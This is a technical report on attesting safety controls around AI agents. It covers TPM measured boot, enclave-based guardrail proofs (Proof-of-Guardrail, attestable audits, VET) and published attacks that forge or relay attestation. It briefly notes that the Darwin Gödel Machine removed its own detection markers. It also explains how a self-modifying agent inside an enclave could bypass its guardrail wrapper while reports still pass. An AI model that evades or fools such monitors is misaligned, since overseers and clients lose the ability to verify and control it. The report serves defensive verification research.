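The company promised that the agent never writes to the folder. Matching hashes don't quite establish this, because the agent could have changed a file and restored it between two readings. Evidence that the operating system blocks the agent from writing there would be stronger, provided the operating system is sound. Thomas and colleagues, from the University of Kansas, the MITRE Corporation and the US National Security Agency, built a system that provides this kind of evidence for a mail filter.

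Their machine passes email from a restricted network to a more open one. Four programs receive each message, rewrite it, check it and send it on, and configuration files hold the rules for rewriting and checking. The example agent's gateway does a similar job. In both cases, outsiders want to know that everything goes through the approved programs and that those programs follow approved rules.

The evidence comes from four layers:

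1. The TPM holds the boot measurements.
2. Two kernel modules, SELinux and IMA, restrict what runs and what each program can touch. SELinux (Security-Enhanced Linux) labels programs and files, and its policy states which labels may interact. These rules bind even root, and the machine cannot change them until it restarts.
3. An attestation manager collects evidence in a fixed order.
4. Small programs each take one measurement or request one signature, then exit.

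The manager first runs LKIM, a tool that examines the running kernel's code and data structures for signs of tampering. It measures the mail programs afterwards, because a corrupted kernel can falsify any measurement of the programs running on it. Each mail program exits after handling one message, so a malicious message cannot leave a corrupted program behind for the next one. The kernel can't restart for every message, so LKIM must examine it repeatedly.

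The design also restricts the key that signs the evidence, so that the TPM can use it only while registers 4, 7, 8, 9 and 11 hold the approved values. If someone starts the machine with a different SELinux policy, the key is unusable and clients get no valid report.

Thomas and colleagues assume an adversary who can log in as root, replace files, start the machine with other software, send malicious messages, and corrupt the kernel and then quickly repair it. They exclude changes to the hardware or firmware. They also exclude an adversary fast enough to corrupt the kernel after an attestation begins and before the client acts on the result.

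Thomas and colleagues also exclude two weaknesses in their own design. LKIM gets its information from the kernel it is examining, so a rootkit (malware hidden in the kernel) written with LKIM in mind could give it false information. Anyone who controls the kernel, even briefly, can also get a secret that authorizes use of the signing key. The team proposes changes to Linux and LKIM that would remove both weaknesses. Disclosing them helps clients, who might otherwise take a passing report as ruling out any kernel rootkit.

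In tests, Thomas and colleagues altered each item measured at boot, and every time the signing key became unavailable. LKIM detected a malicious kernel module at its next measurement. A separate measurement detected a replaced SELinux policy, and the system detected malicious substitutes for each of the mail programs. But Thomas and colleagues showed that a corrupted kernel can disable IMA, after which an attacker could replace the measuring programs with dummies that always report good results. That attack falls under the exclusion for design weaknesses. They did not test replayed or forged reports, but argued from the design that both would fail.

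They also used software to search for every order of corruption and repair that could escape detection, and it found none under the full set of assumptions. Relaxing any one of the assumptions about firmware, fixed policies, timing or the two weaknesses made a successful attack possible.

The protection slowed the machine only slightly. Over ten minutes the machine processed 84,060 requests without attestation and 82,956 with an attestation every 15 seconds, a reduction of 1.3%. Compiling the Linux kernel took 2.3% longer. One attestation took 5.48 seconds on average, and LKIM took 5.05 seconds of that. The prototype used a software emulation of a TPM, so these measurements don't include the delays of a physical chip, and the tests didn't measure how well a real TPM protects its keys.

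Thomas and colleagues also sketched, but did not build, a version for AMD SEV-SNP, a processor feature that encrypts a virtual machine's memory and protects it from the software that hosts the machine. SEV-SNP divides the virtual machine into four privilege levels. LKIM could run at a level where it can read the kernel's memory but the kernel cannot access LKIM's, and the signing key could be kept at another level that the kernel cannot access. This would address both weaknesses, although researchers have also broken SEV-SNP's protections under some conditions. *PS-UIE* (2026) describes an earlier system, VMPL-KMI, that uses the privilege levels to protect kernel modules, and extends the idea to ordinary programs. It notes that without such protection, IMA's evidence depends on the operating system that IMA is meant to check.

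For the example agent, the company could give the policy folder an SELinux label that the agent's programs may read but not write, and sign the policy files for IMA. Clients would then receive evidence that the machine started with that rule and that the kernel passed LKIM's most recent check. These measurements would stay the same when the agent rewrote itself. The guarantee covers only the files the agent is barred from changing, and the auditor still has to read the SELinux policy to confirm that it gives the agent no other way to change them.

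### Published breaks of TPMs and boot checks

This evidence depends on the TPM keeping its keys secret. In *TPM-FAIL* (2019), Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues found that signing times on an Intel firmware TPM and an STMicroelectronics TPM chip varied slightly with the secret key. An attacker who timed many signatures could recover the key and forge reports. Intel issued a firmware update, and STMicroelectronics produced a corrected chip.

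In *faulTPM* (2023), Jacob, Werling and colleagues exposed the internal state of firmware TPMs in AMD processors by disturbing the power supply. The attack requires physical access to the machine. Because it induces hardware faults, a corrected signing routine like the one that followed TPM-FAIL would not prevent it.

In other attacks, which Lacko and Švenda recount, researchers reset certain TPMs while the rest of the machine kept running. This broke the assumption that the registers clear only when the whole machine resets, and the registers could then hold a record that hid a malicious component. Researchers have also eavesdropped on the traffic between a separate TPM chip and the processor. Some recent processors contain the TPM, so an eavesdropper would have to take apart the chip's casing to reach its connections.

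BlackLotus, malware that the security company ESET analysed in 2023, bypassed Secure Boot on Windows machines by using an old Microsoft-signed boot component with a known flaw. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in January 2022, but machines still accepted the old component because its signature remained valid. Microsoft began gradually revoking the old component in May 2023. Measured boot has an advantage here because the old component and its replacement have different hashes, so a verifier can reject the old one as soon as it updates its reference values.

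More recent findings concern the software around the TPM. They include the missing nonce check that Sokolov reported in 2026 and the scattered logs that Lacko and Švenda found. *PRA-TLS* (2026) also describes an experimental study of Keylime and IMA in which unexpected operating-system updates made uncompromised machines fail attestation, and five vulnerabilities let attackers evade detection. Both results matter for a server whose agent is allowed to install software, since frequent false alarms make a real alarm easier to dismiss.

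The hardware attacks matter most if the company keeps the server on its own premises, where its staff can physically reach the TPM that clients rely on to check them. If the company rents a machine from a cloud provider instead, clients must consider who runs the TPM. According to *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023), Google Cloud's TPM for one type of encrypted virtual machine was software managed by Google's hypervisor.

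## Proof-of-Guardrail: attesting a safety filter around an agent

With measured boot, clients must approve a whole server, from its firmware to the programs that start on it. An enclave leaves them less to approve, because the processor or cloud platform isolates one program or virtual machine, measures it at launch and signs a report about it alone. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used an enclave to show outsiders that an agent's answers had gone through a particular safety filter, while the developer kept the agent private.

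### What the launch measurement covers

The main enclave products differ in how much software they isolate. According to Intel, SGX (Software Guard Extensions) lets an application create a protected container in memory. Developers generally have to rewrite their software to use it. Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, even from the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a server. Amazon Web Services (AWS) Nitro Enclaves split off a small virtual machine from a server that a customer rents. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, this machine has no permanent storage, no outside network connection and no way for anyone to log in, and it can exchange data only with the server it came from.

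*AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) describes how SEV-SNP measures a virtual machine. The hypervisor supplies the machine's first pages of memory, and a separate security processor on the AMD chip adds each page and its metadata to a running hash, much as a TPM updates a register. If a dishonest cloud provider supplies an altered page, the final hash will not match the reference value. Software inside the virtual machine can also put any data in a 64-byte field of the signed report, such as a nonce or the hash of a public key. Proof-of-Guardrail uses a similar field to tie a report to one answer.

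A matching hash may cover less than clients expect. Wilke and Scopelliti (2024) explain in *SNPGuard* that the SEV-SNP measurement normally includes only the virtual machine's firmware and the initial state of its processors. With their open-source tool, the hypervisor inserts hashes of the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's options into the firmware before the measurement. The firmware stops the boot if the components don't match these hashes. One of the options is a dm-verity root hash, so the measurement also fixes the contents of the read-only disk.

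Folders that must stay writable go into memory instead. SEV-SNP protects this memory from the cloud provider, but the launch measurement cannot include what software inside the machine later writes there. A self-modifying agent would have to put its new code in one of these folders.

Intel's white paper on TDX describes one register for the pages present when the virtual machine is created and others that software inside the machine extends as it loads more code. A client who relies on those later entries has to trust the software that makes them.

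For Nitro Enclaves, the developer packs a kernel and an application into one image file. The build tool then prints the hashes that a report should contain, as AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* explains. If the source code is public, a client can repeat the build and compute the expected hashes independently. An enclave started in debug mode reports zeros instead of these hashes, so it cannot pass for the approved image.

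The Nitro hypervisor issues these reports, so clients have to trust AWS. Intel and AMD designed their products to protect customers from the cloud provider as well, but customers still have to trust the chip maker.

### From the wrapper to a single answer

A guardrail is a filter that checks an agent's inputs, tool calls or answers, using either fixed rules or another model. People who use an agent online can't tell whether its developer really runs the guardrail it advertises. Jin and colleagues assume a developer who skips or alters the guardrail, through negligence or on purpose, and who won't publish the agent because its prompts are trade secrets. Their design works as follows:

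1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail and its settings into a wrapper program, also open source, and builds an enclave image from it.
2. The platform loads the wrapper and measures it.
3. The developer loads the private agent into the running wrapper. The agent arrives after the measurement, so it has no effect on the hash.
4. A client sends an input $x$. The wrapper passes it to the agent, applies the guardrail and obtains an answer $r$.
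5. The wrapper computes $d = H(x, r)$ and asks the platform for a report containing both $d$ and the wrapper's measurement $m$.
6. The client checks the platform's signature, compares $m$ with the reference value and recomputes $d$ from the input and the answer.

The wrapper's code is public, so clients can confirm that it requests reports only for answers that have gone through the guardrail. The developer could still produce an unfiltered answer on another machine, but could not get a report with the right measurement for that answer.

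If the agent cannot tamper with or bypass the wrapper, the wrapper is thus a reference monitor whose reference value stays fixed even when the agent changes.

Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use many tools and exchange messages with people. The system ran in a Nitro enclave and called the language model GPT-5.1 over the internet. A start-up script in the enclave isolated the network and started a local server, the only model service OpenClaw could use. This server intercepted all inputs, tool calls and answers and applied the guardrail to them.

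Proof-of-Guardrail also deploys the agent on the messaging platform Telegram, where users can ask it to attest an answer. The hash in this version covers the answer but not the input, so if the agent replies "Yes, that is safe", the attestation report shows that the reply went through the guardrail but not which question it answered.

### Tests, delay and cost

To test the implementation, Jin and colleagues altered a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the report in 100, and the answer shown to the user in another 100. Verification detected the change every time. This confirms that the hashes and signatures work as intended, but none of the trials involved an agent trying to interfere with the wrapper.

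The researchers measured delays with two guardrails. They tested Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on ToxicChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. They tested Loki, which checks an answer's claims by searching the web, on a set of factual questions called FacTool-KBQA.

| Data set | Task | In the enclave | Ordinary server | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Llama Guard 3 | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
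| ToxicChat | Generating the answer | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
| FacTool-KBQA | Loki | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
| FacTool-KBQA | Generating the answer | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |

Creating an attestation report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking one took about 5 milliseconds. Jin and colleagues attribute the slowdown in the table to encryption and network proxies. The percentages are rough because times varied widely. For answers to ToxicChat in the enclave, the standard deviation was 1,663 milliseconds, more than twice the slowdown. The choice of guardrail can also affect response time more than the enclave does, since Loki took about 16 seconds even on the ordinary server.

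The enclave's server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw. Over 30 days, that is about $138 instead of $7.50. The enclave needs a larger server because AWS doesn't support enclaves on the small type and because the enclave must keep its kernel, software libraries and data in memory. AWS charges nothing extra for the enclave itself, so a company that already rents a larger server would see a smaller increase.

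### Why a filtered answer can still be unsafe

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the proof as proof of safety, and their own accuracy figures show why. On unsafe content, Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 0.54, meaning that it caught 54% of the unsafe examples. Its precision was 0.59, meaning that 59% of the examples it flagged were in fact unsafe. The F1 score combines the two:

$F_1 = \dfrac{2 \times 0.59 \times 0.54}{0.59 + 0.54} \approx 0.56$

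The filter would miss about 46 out of 100 unsafe examples, and each of them could still come with a valid attestation report. Loki did better, with an F1 of 0.76 on false answers and 0.67 on true ones.

A malicious developer can also look for harmful answers that the guardrail lets through. Publishing the guardrail makes this easier, but clients need its code to compute the reference value. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent whose developer has defeated its guardrail, so that it misleads users while still presenting a genuine proof. They recommend that clients insist on guardrails that the research community has tested and regards as best practice. This would keep out weak guardrails, but a developer could still search for gaps in a good one.

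In the experiments, the wrapper sent text to Llama Guard 3, which ran outside the enclave, and acted on the reply. It reached the model through OpenRouter, an online service that gives access to many models. The measurement therefore covered the code that called Llama Guard 3, but not the model itself. Jin and colleagues note that the wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine service, and they leave clients to decide whether to trust that service.

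This problem is common with agents because they depend on many outside components. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of enclaves for AI agents, points out that protecting the model does not automatically protect the agent's memory, tools or connections. The survey found no established framework that protects an agent from end to end.

### When the agent can reach the wrapper

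For an agent that rewrites itself, a more serious limit than the filter's accuracy is that the agent runs unmeasured in the same enclave as the wrapper. If it can execute arbitrary commands there, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. The client's check would still pass, because the report would contain the wrapper's original measurement, taken at launch.

The enclave protects the guardrail from the host but not from the agent, which also runs inside it. Sahara AI, where several of the Proof-of-Guardrail researchers work, therefore makes the assurance in its *ClawGuard* post conditional on "no arbitrary command execution inside the enclave".

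Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer load only non-executable prompts, and fixing any vulnerabilities in the wrapper. The private agent would then consist of instructions to a language model, and all the programs in the enclave would initially come from the measured image. If that image contained a tool for running shell commands, prompts instructing the model to use it could still cause trouble. An auditor would therefore have to examine both the guardrail and what every tool in the image allows.

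The restriction prevents much of what a self-modifying agent is meant to do. The agent could still revise its own instructions, as the agents in Tayebati and colleagues' experiments did by proposing written rules. But the Darwin Gödel Machine could not have given itself a tool for replacing a single string in a file, because that changed its Python program. The developer could add such a tool to the image, but this would change the image's hash, and someone would have to review the new image before clients accepted it, so the agent's code could change only as fast as people could review it.

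The example company's promises cover everything its agent does, but even a wrapper that the agent cannot reach provides evidence about only one answer at a time. A valid report doesn't show that the agent sent no more than 100 requests that hour, or that the company isn't running a second copy without the wrapper. If the wrapper kept the request count in memory, restarting the enclave would erase it. Jin and colleagues tested guardrails for unsafe content and false claims, but not for rate limits, protected files or logs.

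### Attesting the model or the configuration instead

Two other designs attest different parts of the system. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) attests a model together with its test results. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) attests that an output came from the model and tools an agent is supposed to use.

| Design | What the evidence identifies | What can change without affecting it |
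|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | The wrapper, the answer and usually the input | The private agent |
| Attestable audits | The model, its tests and score, the prompt and the response | Software outside the enclave that writes prompts or acts on responses |
| VET | The declared model and tools, and the output | The company and server running the agent |

In an attestable audit, the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions to an enclave, and the model's developer sends the encrypted model. Neither has to show its material to the other. The enclave runs the tests and signs a report that ties the score to hashes of the model, the code and the questions. It publishes this report in a transparency log, a public append-only list.

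When someone later wants to use the model, an enclave loads it, checks its hash against the one in the published report, and stops if they differ. Each response then comes with a report that links it to the prompt, the model and the score.

This works well for a model that stays the same. If the developer retrains it, the hash changes and the tests have to run again. Jin and colleagues say an advantage of their design is that a developer can adopt a tested guardrail without repeating a full audit.

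An attestable audit could also miss changes to an agent whose model stays fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only the code around its model, so the model would still have matched its audit after the agent removed its detection markers.

The prototype ran a compressed version of the language model Llama-3.1-8B in a Nitro enclave. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) cost $5.80 there, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary server with the same number of processor cores and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues conclude that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the graphics processor, but by these prices it cost about 48 times as much, and 21.7 is the ratio for the ordinary server. They expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times with enclaves that include graphics processors.

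Schnabl and colleagues also run the model and the auditor's code in a sandbox inside the enclave, so neither can interfere with the code that produces the reports. The non-executable prompts in Proof-of-Guardrail serve a similar purpose. A sandbox can contain programs as well as prompts, but clients then have to trust that nothing can escape it.

VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) treats the host, the company in the running example, as the main adversary. Each agent has an identity document that lists its model and tools and how to verify each one. The hash of this document is the agent's identifier. An output comes with proofs that the listed components produced the steps leading to it, and the combined proof is only as strong as the weakest individual proof.

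Many agents call models and tools through online services that they can't modify. One of VET's two main ways of verifying those calls is to route them through an enclave that attests what passed between the agent and the service. In tests, this usually made calls take 1% to 20% longer. But the enclave handles the unencrypted data, and Grigor and colleagues warn that attackers have extracted keys from enclaves, which can also let them forge reports.

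The other way uses a notary, a separate party that helps run the encrypted connection and signs a commitment to the exchange without seeing its contents. This typically added 15% to 80% to the time for the first message. The overhead grew with the length of the conversation, and by the 32nd message, calls took between about two and nearly eight times as long as direct ones.

Grigor and colleagues used both methods in VeriTrade, a trading agent. An enclave attested the public market data, and a notary attested the calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that made the decisions. Decisions took 5.8 seconds on average with the notary and 4.2 seconds when the model calls went through the enclave instead. Either method can show that a reply came from the named service, but clients still have to trust the service to run the model it advertises.

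If a self-modifying agent added a tool, its identity document would need a new entry, and the agent would get a new identifier. Clients would learn that the configuration had changed, but not whether the safeguards were still in place.

VET also can't stop the host from reusing old proofs or from delaying or withholding results. A dishonest host could run the trading agent ten times and publish only the decision it liked, with a genuine proof. Proofs of individual outputs are therefore not enough for the company's third promise, an honest audit record, because clients also need to know that no entries are missing. Other researchers have tried to provide that assurance with signed records of an agent's tool calls.

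## TEE.fail, DDRop, Mior and relayed evidence: published breaks of enclave attestation

A client can rely on an enclave's attestation report only if the processor's signing key is still secret, the measurement in the report is true, and the client's connection ends at the machine the report describes. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published attacks on each of these conditions. The hardware attacks all assume an attacker who already controls the server's software, which in the case of the example agent could be the company itself.

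### TEE.fail: a stolen signing key

TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave. Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm van Schaik LLC disclosed TEE.fail in October 2025. They assume an attacker who controls the operating system and has physical access to the server, and so can observe the traffic between its processor and its memory. Earlier work had estimated that the necessary equipment would cost around $170,000, but they observed this traffic with equipment that cost under $1,000.

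The processor encrypts an enclave's memory, but on these servers the encryption is deterministic, so repeated data produces repeated ciphertext. The team used these repetitions to recover the key that an Intel machine's attestation depends on. The machine had the status "UpToDate", so a verifier that required the latest patches would have trusted it fully.

With this key, the example company could present a valid report naming the approved gateway while its server ran neither the gateway nor an enclave. Intel SGX and TDX depend on the same kind of key, so the theft broke attestation for both.

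The team also tested the forgery against services in use. One was BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain ecosystem, which handles millions of dollars a month and uses TDX so that users don't have to trust its operators. A malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and profit from them undetected.

The attack also affects Nvidia, whose graphics processors produce their own attestation reports. With a forged Intel report, the team could present a report from another computer's graphics processor as if it came from theirs, without needing a key from the graphics processor. They then ran AI software without any enclave protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation. This is a problem for attesting large models cheaply, because Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves that include graphics processors to reduce the cost of attestable audits.

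Chuang and colleagues describe extracting keys from a cryptographic library running inside a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. AMD's newest processors have ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory. This did not prevent the extraction, because the attackers observed the memory traffic directly.

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced that it would provide no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel also considered physical attacks out of scope and, according to Chuang and colleagues, indicated that no microcode update could change the memory encryption in its current processors. The researchers therefore expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

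### DDRop: genuine memory that is out of date

In DDRop, the signing key stays secret, but a genuine processor signs a false measurement. Researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed the attack in September 2026. The attacker needs one brief visit to the server to install a device with about $159 of parts, and does the rest in software. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that the attacker controls the hypervisor and the firmware, which enclave designs already take into account.

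DDRop makes writes to memory disappear. It exploits the lack of a guarantee called freshness. The processor can confirm that the memory is encrypted, but not that it holds the latest value. Suppose a gateway in an enclave keeps version 1 of a policy in memory and later tries to overwrite it with version 2. If DDRop drops the second write, the memory still holds version 1, which the processor decrypts without any error and treats as current.

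Chip makers gave up replay protection to encrypt the larger amounts of memory that cloud customers need. SGX on older personal computers had this protection, but Chuang and colleagues put its limit on encrypted memory at 512 MB, compared with 1 TB for the server design that replaced it.

A nonce does not solve this problem, because it shows only that the signature is recent, not that the values in memory from which the processor prepared the report are. On Intel TDX, the researchers started their own virtual machine and gave it the launch measurement of a legitimate one. The processor then issued a valid report containing the forged measurement, so a client would have accepted a virtual machine with a back door as the approved one.

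The researchers also read the memory of another customer's virtual machine on TDX and switched such a machine into debug mode. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that they showed these two results only in TDX's default mode. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that TDX's optional mode with stronger integrity checks does not stop attackers from forging the measurement of their own virtual machine. The forgery is what concerns the example agent's clients, because the company would be launching its own machine and would not need to break into anyone else's.

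DDRop also works against SGX on servers and against AMD SEV-SNP, but the team showed forged reports only for TDX. They told Intel and AMD about the attack before publishing it.

### Mior and Skyfall: attacks by whoever controls the host

Mior, an attack on AMD SEV-SNP by researchers at ETH Zurich, doesn't require opening the server. *Mior* (2026) describes it as software-only. The attacker must control the hypervisor, the BIOS (the server's firmware) and a device attached to the server. Cloud providers and anyone who runs their own server control all three.

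Mior interferes with SEV-SNP as it starts, so the server finishes booting with part of its memory protection missing. The researchers then made a malicious virtual machine produce attestation reports that described a harmless one. In a separate test, they read and changed a protected virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). Both tests succeeded with ciphertext hiding turned on.

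The evidence comes from a single chip, AMD's Zen 5 EPYC 9135. The researchers think Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be vulnerable, but had no setup to test them. They ran a modified BIOS, which is a fair test because AMD's threat model explicitly treats the BIOS as untrusted.

AMD therefore treated Mior as a flaw to fix. It lists new SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the matching platform firmware in December, with fixes for embedded chips to follow. Customers get the update from their server's maker. Someone then has to install it, and for the example agent that may be the company.

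The fix for Mior may not be the last. Mior follows Fabricked, an attack from ETH Zurich that also let a malicious host forge SEV-SNP reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* dates that attack to April 2026. AMD had already issued firmware against Fabricked, but that firmware does not prevent Mior, which is a separate flaw.

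Skyfall, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google published in the same week of November as the news of Mior, lets a malicious hypervisor read protected data that a virtual machine has left inside the processor. The team recovered a virtual machine's saved register values and, after making some changes to its kernel to simplify the test, its disk-encryption key. *SKYFALL* identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-40671. AMD dated its microcode fix 12 August and scheduled the platform firmware for November.

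A leak does not by itself make an attestation report false. If Skyfall exposed the memory of the company's gateway, a report naming the approved gateway would still be correct because that gateway would be running, but the clients' data would no longer be secret. TEE.fail also began as a leak, but it led to forgery because it exposed the secret that attestation signatures depend on.

### Whether physical attacks count

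AMD had given the same answer to an earlier attack as it gave to TEE.fail. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, it declined to fix an attack that required access to the motherboard, because its threat model excludes such attacks. Some of the researchers who reported that attack later worked on DDRop.

The same threat model treats the cloud provider as untrusted in almost every other respect. In Powell's slides for AMD, the provider might run a malicious hypervisor, install malicious devices or misconfigure the platform, and customers trust it only to keep the machine available. The model therefore includes software attacks by the provider but excludes memory tampering by one of its technicians.

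AMD has made at least one exception, for an attack described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. The attack requires physical access and falls outside the threat model, but AMD released mitigations in December 2025 as an additional layer of defence. AMD may have treated this attack differently from TEE.fail partly because new firmware could address it, whereas TEE.fail depends on how the chip encrypts memory.

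Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, accepts that the attacks need physical access but says this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". De Meulemeester and colleagues similarly argue that enclaves are meant to protect data even from the cloud provider. The possible attackers they name are data-centre staff and contractors, people who handle the hardware before it is installed, and authorities who can compel access.

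Companies that use or sell enclaves have made it even less clear whether enclaves withstand physical attacks. Wombatech's *new physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) collects their statements. Nvidia claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and Anthropic wrote that the enclaves it was considering for chat sessions included protections against physical attacks. Microsoft's marketing discussed the protections at length without mentioning that physical attacks were excluded. A client who read only these statements would have had no reason to ask who had physical access to the server.

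The exclusion is reasonable for the customers AMD and Intel seem to have had in mind. If a bank rents a machine from a large cloud provider, the provider has locked buildings, many customers and little interest in the bank's data. But Chuang and colleagues point out that server enclaves rely on the operator for physical security, while many applications use enclaves so that nobody has to trust the operator. For those applications, the exclusion leaves out the main adversary.

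The example agent's clients are in that situation if the company keeps the server on its own premises. At $159 or even $1,000, such attacks no longer require an expensive laboratory. A valid report from a machine in the company's building therefore shows that the company either runs the approved software or has made some effort to cheat.

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but can still make attacks from the host harder. The technology would probably deter a company that was merely careless or mildly tempted, but it would do less against one with a lot of money at stake.

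If the company rents an enclave from a cloud provider instead, it would need help from the provider's staff to mount TEE.fail or DDRop. Clients then have to trust the provider, as they already do with AWS's Nitro enclaves.

### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

When a report is relayed, the client receives an unaltered report from a genuine enclave, but its connection ends at another machine, which receives its data. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that a client has to establish that the environment it approves is also the one that receives its messages. In the case of the example agent, a client could verify the approved gateway and then send its work to a server without an approved gateway.

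The flaw lies in attested TLS. TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web connections, begins with a handshake in which the two ends agree on keys and the server proves its identity. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, which many designs send during the handshake. To tie the report to the connection, the enclave puts a value from the handshake into the report's free field, where Proof-of-Guardrail puts the hash of an answer.

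Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led the research that found the problem. An earlier analysis, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, had reported diversion attacks on Intel's RA-TLS protocol and on a draft internet standard. In a diversion attack, a connection meant for one server silently goes to a compromised one. Sardar then worked with Viacheslav Dubeyko of IBM and Jean-Marie Jacquet of the University of Namur on relay attacks, which remain possible even in designs that prevent diversion.

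They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. In simplified notation, the property they checked was

$\text{Client}(e, x) \wedge \text{Server}(e, y) \Rightarrow x = y$

for every piece of evidence $e$. If the client accepts $e$ on a connection with secret $x$, and the server issued $e$ on a connection with secret $y$, then the two secrets must be the same. In a relay they differ, because there are two connections and the same report appears on both.

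A TLS connection has several secrets, so the researchers distinguished three levels. The first concerns the initial secret that the two ends agree on, the second the key that protects the rest of the client's handshake, and the third the key that protects the data the client sends afterwards. The third implies the other two, and it is the one a client needs. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and all seven allowed relaying:

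| Value in the report | Where it was in use |
|---|---|
| The client's random number from the TLS handshake | Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp |
| A separate nonce from the client, for attestation | |
| A value derived from the client's opening message (an "early exporter") | |
| The server's public key | |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a prototype of the Confidential Computing Consortium |
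| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | A version of the draft internet standard |

None of these values contains a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. A nonce rules out an old report, but it doesn't prevent relaying, because anyone can pass it on. Before Trail of Bits reviewed WhatsApp's system, the system's reports contained no nonce from the client, so someone who had compromised an enclave once could have reused its old report indefinitely (Trail of Bits, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). The design that Sardar and colleagues analysed did include a nonce but was still vulnerable to relaying.

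The public key offers more protection, but only while the matching private key stays inside the enclave. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) states this condition. The relay works against these designs if the private key has leaked or someone else has a copy, for example because the operator supplied the key from outside. A client checking the example company would therefore want to know where the key came from.

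CVE-2026-33697, a vulnerability in Cocos AI, was published on 26 March 2026 with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as vulnerable on both AMD and Intel processors. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists no complete workaround but recommends up-to-date firmware and stricter checks of the attestation report to reduce the risk.

Other responses came more slowly. Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, date their first disclosure to a vendor to 7 October 2025. Cocos AI publicly acknowledged the attack in February 2026 and set out a plan to address it. In July, the Consortium's prototype was archived, the draft standard's authors withdrew it, and Edgeless Systems published an advisory with a severity of 7.4. The timeline lists no acknowledgement from Meta. A successor to the withdrawn draft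 ties the report to the handshake differently, but Sardar and colleagues say it still lacks a shared secret.

They compare their score of 7.5 with those of hardware attacks, such as 5.9 for Fabricked, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in the field. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because TEE.fail, which allowed forgery on fully updated machines, has no CVE entry and so no score. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, stresses that the relay finding concerns the protocol and leaves the hardware's root of trust intact. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a design that it says already avoids the flaw, but the distinction is correct, and it means better software can fix the problem.

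Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake, when the report can be tied to the secret that protects the client's data. Their repair for attestation during the handshake reaches only the second level, and they doubt any such repair can reach the third. Attesting after the handshake also suits a self-modifying agent, since a client would want new reports during a long-lived connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* proposes another remedy, TLSLatch, which ties the report to the connection that receives the data and checks the service's identity separately.

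### What a verifier can still check

A verifier can refuse machines with old firmware. An AMD chip derives its report-signing key from a secret seed and its firmware version, so a machine with old firmware should be unable to sign as an updated one. For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the minimum firmware version for each processor family, and a verifier can compare that minimum with the version in the evidence. WhatsApp's app enforces such minimums using AMD-signed data. The check works best against flaws that new firmware can fix, such as Mior.

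Checking that firmware is up to date offers limited protection. TEE.fail worked on machines with current patches. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used a software-only attack to extract the secret seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Anyone with the seed can derive the signing key for any firmware version, so a high version number on an affected chip no longer shows that its firmware is up to date.

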